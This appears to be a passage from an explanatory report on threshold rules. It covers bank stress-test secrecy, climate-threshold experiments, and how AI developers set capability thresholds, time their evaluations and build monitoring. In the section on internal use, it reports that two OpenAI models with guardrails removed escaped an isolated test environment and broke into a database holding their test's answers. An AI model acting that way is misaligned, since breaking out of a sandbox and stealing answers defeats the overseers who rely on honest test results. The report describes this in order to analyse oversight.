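A bank with the safe asset always passes, and neither side gains or loses. A bank with the risky asset passes if $s$ reaches the threshold. If it fails, it must swap the risky asset for the safe one and bear a cost $c$, such as a fall in its share price. With a chance $p$ of passing, the bank buys the risky asset when $pu \ge (1-p)c$, or

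$$p \ge \frac{c}{c+u}.$$

If the regulator reveals $s$, the bank knows whether it will pass. It buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough, even if it knows the regulator's model is wrong and the asset is dangerous. Regulators fear this kind of gaming. If $s$ is secret, $p$ depends on the asset's true quality, because better assets tend to get better estimates. The bank then uses its own knowledge to avoid the worst assets. But if failing is costly or the test is hard, it also avoids some assets that would benefit society.

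An invented example shows both effects. Good and bad assets are equally common. A good one is worth $10 million to society and a bad one costs it $10 million, while the bank gains $5 million from either. The regulator's estimate is high for 60% of good assets and 10% of bad ones, medium for 30% of each, and low for the rest. A hard test passes only high estimates, and an easy test also passes medium ones. The table gives the average value to society per bank.

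| Policy | Failing costs the bank $9 million | Failing costs the bank $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate, either test | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Secret, hard test | 0 | $3.0 million |
| Secret, easy test | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Hard test, reveal only low estimates | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Easy test, reveal only high estimates | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |

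When failing costs $9 million, the bank buys a risky asset only if its chance of passing is at least 64%. In a secret hard test, even a good asset has only a 60% chance, so the bank buys nothing. In an easy test, a good asset has a 90% chance and a bad one has a 40% chance, so the bank buys only good assets. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the threshold freely, because the regulator can make the test easier until the bank stops being too cautious.

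When failing costs only $3 million, a 37.5% chance of passing is enough to make buying a bad asset worthwhile. The secret easy test no longer deters these purchases, because a bad asset has a 40% chance of passing it, and the hard test fails four good assets in ten. The regulator's best option is then to use the easy test and tell the bank whenever the estimate is high. A bank that hears nothing knows its estimate is medium or low, which lowers a bad asset's chance of passing to 33%, so the bank doesn't buy. The drawback is that a bank with a bad asset and a high estimate now buys with confidence.

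Sometimes the regulator can't change the threshold, for instance because a law sets it. If the hard test is compulsory and failing costs $9 million, secrecy is the worst policy in the table. If the regulator instead warns the bank about low estimates, the bank is confident enough to buy good assets when it hears no warning.

Secrecy also does badly if banks differ greatly and all face the same threshold. If half the banks don't mind failing at all and the other half won't take any risk of it, then under secrecy the first half buy everything and the second half buy nothing. The average is $1.25 million, half of what revealing the estimate yields. The two kinds of bank in the table don't differ enough for this, since the secret easy test still averages $3.5 million with a mixture of them.

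As on the road, secrecy works best when the penalty matters to the operator. In the theory, a regulator that could set any penalty for failure would keep its model secret, pass almost every bank and still deter nearly all the bad purchases. Partial disclosure also requires a regulator that keeps its promises, because once it has seen a high estimate, it would prefer to keep quiet so that the bank stays cautious.

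The bank in the model above can't falsify anything, unlike the cities that altered pollution readings. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, lets the bank distort its report on its own assets, and finds that disclosure sometimes reduces the distortion. In Zhao's analysis, the regulator should publish its model's results when passing a bad asset and failing a good one are about equally harmful, because a bank that knows the results then distorts its report less when the bad asset would do more damage. Secrecy is better when one error is much worse than the other, because publication would show the bank when a false report is most likely to work.

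### What the Federal Reserve publishes

The Federal Reserve at first described its stress test models only broadly. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a governor, warned that with full disclosure banks would take risks wherever the test measured them badly. The Federal Reserve (2019) later decided to release much more, including some equations and the results for hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams point out that even these examples could do harm, because banks might crowd into the portfolios whose results they can predict, and would then lose money together.

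In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models in full. It released the equations, variables and coefficients of every model, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks will plan better, and may lend more, if they know how much capital each line of business requires. This is the underinvestment argument in Leitner and Williams's model.

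Michael Barr, a governor who had led supervision until early 2025, voted against it. Earlier that year he had argued that banks would arrange their balance sheets to pass the published test instead of preparing for a range of shocks, as American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported. His predecessor Randal Quarles had accepted in 2018 that some banks might do this, but thought examiners could catch them, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Quarles's answer depends on examiners acting on what they find, and in the 2008 crisis they often acted late.

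The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Before each year's test, the public can now comment on the hypothetical recession and on any major change to the models. Barr dissented again, arguing that the test would lose its credibility (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*). Nobody can know yet how banks will respond, because the first test under the final rules is in 2027.

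Publishing stress test models for comment has already delayed an update to banks' capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). All 32 banks in the June test stayed above their minimum capital, but the Federal Reserve did not use the results to update their requirements (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

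The 2025 proposal would also move the date of the tested balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, to leave time for comments, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*. The figures would then be about nine months old when the results come out in June, instead of six. The earlier date would make one kind of gaming harder, because the proposed recession scenario would come out by 15 October, too late for a bank to adjust its September balance sheet to it. Banks could still adjust their balance sheets to the models, which are public all year.

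From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two annual tests. The Federal Reserve expects its combined changes to reduce year-to-year volatility by about half. Averaging alone would do that if the errors in successive tests were independent. Averaging also adds half a year to the lag, and if a bank takes on more risk, its buffer will rise by only half the full amount after the first test.

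### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Keeping a rule secret creates uncertainty on purpose, but people are often uncertain about the danger itself. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about the danger affects cooperation. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, a "catastrophe" cost every member about €15.

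Students in half the groups knew they needed 150 chips, while the rest knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. That number was determined by spinning a wheel after they had paid. In half of each set of groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

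| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group pledge | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Number of chips needed | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

The incentives explain most of the difference. Suppose a group knows it needs 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 135. The last student's 15 chips cost €6, return €0.75 and prevent a loss of €15, so they are worth buying. When the number is uncertain, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Adding the usual €0.05 return, a student who buys an expensive chip gets back €0.20 for €1, although the group as a whole gets €2. Everyone would gain if the group bought all 200 chips, but each student does better by not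 buying the expensive ones.

Students in the uncertain groups pledged slightly more than the others but contributed half as much. Four of those 20 groups contributed enough to have between a 7% and 20% chance of escape, but all four failed when the wheel was spun. Two of the groups that knew the threshold also failed, each because one student broke a pledge. The stakes were small and the students all faced the same costs, which isn't true of countries or companies, so real negotiations would probably succeed less often.

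Reducing the uncertainty can be enough. If the number of chips needed lies in a range of width $W$, one more chip within the range is worth $15/W + 0.05$ euros to its buyer. Expensive chips cost €1, so full cooperation can hold if $W$ is below about 16. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, reports a later experiment in which behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line of this kind.

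Knowing the threshold helps the students cooperate because it is the actual limit. Every chip counts towards it, and a group that reaches 150 is safe. A driver who knows where the police are can avoid the fine while the other nine stretches remain just as dangerous. The students also all want to avoid the catastrophe and need a reason to trust one another, while the driver wants to speed and cares only about the fine.

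An official threshold can't simply replace an unknown limit. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that negotiators believe in a danger point only if it comes from science, not politics. They suggest using penalties instead, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Those restrictions gave each country a reason to join even if it didn't know exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take.

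### What can be published separately

Regulators can decide separately whether to publish the threshold, the test, its timing and the consequence of crossing.

None of these models supports hiding the threshold. In them, drivers know the speed limit and banks know the pass mark. Keeping the pass mark secret and the model public would also leave a bank unsure whether it would pass, but outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator had moved the mark to spare a favoured bank. The regulator would then lose the main advantage of a rule over discretion. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments support publishing the best estimate of the limit as well, if the remaining uncertainty is small.

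The case for secrecy is stronger for the test than for the threshold. Lazear's argument supports hiding exam questions from students who learn easily, and Leitner and Williams's supports hiding the model if the regulator can adjust the threshold accordingly. AI developers also have to choose whether to hide the content of their capability evaluations. The catastrophe experiments offer no guidance here because they had no hidden test, and the student participants saw exactly what everyone had bought.

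Whether to announce the timing of inspections depends on the penalty, as it does for the position of the patrol car. If an inspector can visit on one day in ten, surprise visits deter cheating on all ten days when the penalty is more than ten times the gain from cheating. With a smaller penalty, the inspector should announce a shorter period and concentrate the visits there. In Leitner and Williams's model, the bank always knows that a test is coming, so the model gives no reason for surprise tests. In the catastrophe experiments, everyone chose at the same time and timing played no part.

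The penalty should be public, because secrecy about the test or its timing deters only people who know that failure carries a heavy penalty. The size of the harm can remain uncertain. All ten experimental groups that knew how many chips were needed to avoid a catastrophe, but not how large the loss would be, avoided it.

These models also leave out measurement lag. In Lazear's model, police see a speeding car at once. A bank manager whose penalty would come years later may leave before then and escape it. If drivers in the road example had a 40% chance of escaping the fine in the same way, the average fine would fall from $30 to $18. That is less than the $20 gain from speeding, so secrecy would no longer deter anyone.

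In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank that fails the test swaps its risky asset for a safe one before the asset has lost any money. If the test came after the losses began, the case for secrecy would weaken, because a bank that can't see the estimate may buy an asset that is going to fail and hold it until the test, while a bank that sees the estimate never buys one. Their framework is also static, as they acknowledge, whereas real regulators keep updating their models.

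Barrett and Dannenberg's students bought their chips in a single round. Over several rounds, they might have bought more as they saw the danger approach. With a long measurement lag, they might see the danger only after crossing the limit.

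## Where does measurement lag in the capability thresholds of AI developers?

A capability evaluation can give a result within days, much sooner than an infection shows up in hospital admissions or a bad loan shows up in a bank's capital. AI developers can still respond late, because they may test too rarely, their tests may reveal only part of what a model can do, and safeguards take time to build. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which define capability thresholds.

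### What three developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

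OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal advisory group considers the scores alongside other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A score therefore prompts a review, whereas regulators categorize a bank automatically by its capital ratio.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google assesses a new model against them before first releasing it outside the company. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower thresholds but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

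Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model.

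| Developer | During development or internal use | At release | Not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection against theft from High; at Critical, further safeguards, or a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Safeguards against misuse from High | Safeguards may weaken if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google | Safeguards before high-risk internal use, but only for thresholds on AI research and loss of control | Assessment of each new model, and safeguards if it has reached a threshold | Recommended security levels, which Google may replace with what it judges adequate |
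| Anthropic | Published analysis within 30 days of judging an internal model significantly riskier | Published analysis of any significantly more capable model; existing protections against weapons misuse | Industry recommendations and the goals in its safety roadmap |

Some laws set their thresholds in training computation instead. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers OpenAI's legal duties, depends on compute thresholds of this kind, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

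A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before starting it, so training computation is an indicator that leads the hazard. It is a crude one because it doesn't account for how well the developer uses the computation. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would match one trained two years earlier with $9 \times 10^{25}$. A fixed legal threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models.

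### Where the time goes

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. OpenAI and Google tie their main tests to releases, so the interval between tests depends on how often they release a model. Capabilities can change a lot in six months. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by early August it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, was Critical. A developer that tested only twice a year could have missed the High stage, just as 108 of the failed American banks skipped the first stage of their rule.

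Outside checks take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Some of the lag comes from tests that miss abilities a model already has. OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings, in a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. An ability the tests missed may appear months later, when someone finds the right prompt or tool.

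ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, gives an idea of the size of this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). A developer that had only the first score would have underestimated the model by about 30 points.

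A test also stops measuring improvement once a model gets a perfect score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the result sets only a minimum for its ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But with only 20 flaws, each one changes the score by five percentage points, so the new test is noisier than a large one.

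Under OpenAI's framework, a model can meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement through either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. At that speed, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 takes about four weeks. If "several" means three, about three generations of models would appear before the lagging indicator was met.

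### Use inside the company

Employees use models before the public does, and sometimes before anyone has finished assessing them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models with their guardrails removed, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The database held the answers to the test they were taking. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that the public had no access to either version. OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents and largest training runs at the time, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every run in which models could use tools.

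Google engineers were already using Gemini 4 Argon for daily work when the company introduced it on 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is dated October. Google may well have finished its assessment before the engineers started using the model, but for misuse risks its framework would have let them start before the assessment was finished.

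Anthropic's 30-day deadline starts when the company decides that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed, which may be well after employees start using it. The deadline also applies only to publication, but Anthropic separately reviews models before internal deployment, a process covered in its *Risk Report* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI similarly added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before any model moved from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

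### Building the safeguards

The response delay begins once a developer knows it needs stronger protection. Google's framework allows the company to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, so designing them can add to the delay. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

Anthropic put off training its next major model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. No incident had forced the delay, so Anthropic could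 do the work before training began.

Some safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Once the system is in place, this part of the response is far faster than closing restaurants or draining a fault.

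### An alert before the threshold

Google's framework accounts for the review interval by setting an *alert threshold* for each critical capability level, designed to fire if the model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the "safety buffer". If progress speeds up, Google may test more often, which shortens $R$ in the margin formula, or move the alert threshold, which lowers $\theta$.

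When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits only to assess how close the model is to the critical level and to draw up a response plan. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may be just to update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but a developer reluctant to act would do the same. An outsider could not tell which explanation was right without knowing how large a buffer Google meant to leave between the alert threshold and the critical level.

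A December 2025 review of AI companies' frameworks criticised them for never quantifying the safety buffer. Google's April 2026 framework still gives no figure for the buffer, the expected rate of progress or the longest time between assessments.

A rough calculation shows why the figure matters. It needs four assumptions:

- The dangerous ability grows in proportion to effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
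- Effective compute grows ninefold a year. Anthropic's policy uses this rate as an example of normal progress, not as a measurement.
- A reading takes one month to report, and readings come every six months, the longest gap Anthropic allows between risk reports.
- Safeguards take six weeks to build, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay.

The worst total delay is then 8.5 months, and the hazard grows by a factor of

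$$9^{8.5/12} \approx 4.7.$$

With readings every six months, the alert threshold would have to be about 21% of the dangerous level. Readings every three months would allow it to rise to 37%. If the speed of progress doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the six-monthly rule would need a threshold of 4.4%. Anthropic's own threshold for research speed describes such a doubling, and the company might not notice it in time. In November 2026 it warned investors that it had failed to identify past accelerations before they happened, according to the news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*.

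Developers also test models between risk reports, so the real delay is usually shorter than 8.5 months. The first assumption is the weakest. If ability instead rises by one fixed step each time effective compute doubles, growth is linear, and with the same figures, the alert should be set 2.2 steps below the critical level.

Test scores can rise much faster than this. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its tasks and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long, but the odds of success (the score divided by the distance to 100%) can. They rose from at most 1 to 99 to nearly 4 to 1, doubling about once a month.

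Suppose a dangerous ability developed at that pace and a score of 50% marked the critical level. With no other delay, the alert would have to fire at 11% if tests were three months apart, and at 1.5% if they were six months apart. Testers could hardly distinguish a score of 1.5% from failure. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, and developers work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, so this pace is probably near the fast end, which a designer setting a margin still has to plan for.

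### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules before any of its models became Critical. It had not yet updated them on the night of 6 August 2026, when it concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

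OpenAI imposed stricter isolation and access controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new standard. On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had earlier paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

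The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had classified at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers (*Safety overview*, 2026).

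OpenAI acted on a suspicion, which gave it 25 days to strengthen its safeguards before it confirmed the finding. The same staged compromise suits a noisy earthquake reading. Google faced similar uncertainty with Argon. As Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model's assessment could not rule out that it had reached several thresholds.

The early response did not remove the overshoot. Astra must have acquired its abilities before the August tests revealed them, so OpenAI had been using controls meant for a High model while developing one that was probably Critical. During those same weeks, it was discovering gaps in its monitoring.

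Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under controls it had just introduced. Its defenders can say that specifying those controls met the condition, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. But the rule lets OpenAI write the standard after a model crosses the threshold and then judge whether it has met that standard, so it constrains the company about as much as leaving the decision to its discretion would.

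OpenAI published evidence that the safeguards had improved. In a test set, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to extract forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Those layers also produce false alarms, and OpenAI warned that they might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). People without early access had two days to examine the Critical finding before the release. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

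### How far the other fields carry over

A capability causes harm only if a person misuses it or the model acts badly on its own, whereas a hospital admission is itself a harm and a bank's losses eventually cost somebody money. The harm from a capability also depends on how well others can defend themselves, and defenders can use the same skill at finding software flaws that attackers use. The danger indicated by a given test score may therefore change, as the danger indicated by a given number of admissions did when Omicron arrived. Health researchers could refit their thresholds each week against recorded deaths. AI developers have no comparable record of severe harms, so they base their thresholds on imagined attacks and expert opinion, and they can't count how many of their alarms were false.

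Capability may also grow in jumps, because a developer trains one large model and then another. Regulators of fluid injection can set a red light to allow for the largest recorded jump in magnitude. AI developers have no agreed scale for measuring a jump, and Anthropic's August report lists possible sudden changes as models get larger among the limits of its assessment. If one step can multiply the hazard by $J$, the threshold must be below $x_{\text{limit}}/J$, no matter how often the developer tests.

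A developer can limit how much a model's capabilities grow between tests by training it gradually and testing along the way, though this takes time. A driller has no similar control over how far a fault slips. Google may test versions of a model at several points in its development, and OpenAI can select a partly trained version for testing if it forecasts severe risk before release. While its largest run was on hold in August, OpenAI trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved.

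A trained model keeps its abilities after training stops, unlike an epidemic, which fades once enough people are immune. Better prompts and tools can add to those abilities, much as trailing earthquakes follow the end of pumping. The factor $C$ in the margin formula represents this growth after the response. Shutting down the computers does nothing about a stolen copy, so protection against theft has to be in place before the model becomes dangerous. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot withdraw them later.

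As long as the weights are secure, though, the developer can control who uses the model, whereas a city cannot control who is exposed to a virus. If the developer assesses the model before release, outsiders are exposed only to hazards the assessment missed. The review interval then matters mainly for training and internal use, where the hazard can grow between tests. OpenAI and Google both used this control in September 2026, when they reserved the strongest cybersecurity features of Astra and nearly all access to Argon for selected users. But these limits don't apply to rivals' models. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese ones are generally six to twelve months behind by Amodei's estimate, so defenders may have only that long to repair the flaws that such a model can find.

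## What happened when Anthropic's research speed neared its own threshold in 2026?

Most capability thresholds describe what a single model can do. Anthropic also has one for how fast its models improve, because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. In the margin formula, this threshold applies to the growth rate $g$ instead of the hazard itself. Doubling $g$ squares the overshoot factor at every other threshold, so a developer needs to know early if $g$ doubles. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, three months after reporting that it had not.

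### What the threshold measures

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings two years of normal progress.
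- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison prevents a return to normal after a slow period from looking like an acceleration.

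In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold does not measure researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run, many of which fail.

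Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold referred to capabilities, not productivity. On 8 July it changed the definition again, so that a constant or slowing pace doesn't count even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace but AI keeps it unchanged, AI has doubled the pace, yet the company has not met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. The change came a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk assessment and made the threshold harder to meet in some cases, though probably not in Anthropic's own, since its pace was rising.

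The rule also has no milder stage. Until February 2026, the policy had a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research, and Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. Anthropic kept only the higher threshold when it rewrote the policy that month, so a pace of 1.5 times the baseline triggers no response. In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

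### Why the pace shows up late

Measuring a speed takes at least two readings, some time apart. Suppose capabilities improve by one unit a month until a certain date and by two units a month after it. A comparison over the past 12 months, made $m$ months after the change, gives a pace of

$$1 + \frac{m}{12}, \qquad 0 \le m \le 12,$$

times the baseline. It shows 1.5 after six months and reaches 2 only after a year. A comparison over three months would reach 2 in three months, but the same error in the test scores would make the estimated speed four times as uncertain.

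Each score also reflects earlier work, because people designed and trained the finished model over the preceding months. METR dates the start of the company's acceleration to about October 2025, but much of the evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of the pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the baseline. People who could see only the released models could reasonably argue that the trend had not changed.

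In May, METR (2026) had asked Anthropic for more leading indicators in a review of the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR found the sample too small and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The risk report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk from the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

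### From August to November

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

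The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

METR read the private version and used one of the leading indicators in it to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2". In its review of 5 November, METR called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

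Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

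A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But anyone who read only the system card missed the more important finding. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Companies can be liable for leaving known risks out of a prospectus, which may explain why the news appeared there first.

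### How precise was 1.97?

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Estimate for October 2026 | Pace relative to earlier trend | Range |
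|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions about task difficulty | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgment of most METR staff on the project | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from assumptions that mostly fit the data about equally well. All three estimates concern well-specified tasks with results that are easy to grade, so the pace may differ for open-ended research.

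If 1.9 is the middle estimate and the error is lognormal, the upper end of the first range implies about a 40% chance that the pace was above 2. By the formula for false alarms, waiting at 40% makes sense only if a false alarm does at least two-thirds as much harm as a missed crossing. Most of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold improve security, monitoring and outside review. They would be useful even after a false alarm, which is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. A long halt to development would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it would require stronger evidence.

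The policy requires AI's role in the acceleration to be only plausible, but it does not specify how sure Anthropic must be of the doubling itself. In August, the company in effect treated the threshold as unmet until the evidence showed otherwise.

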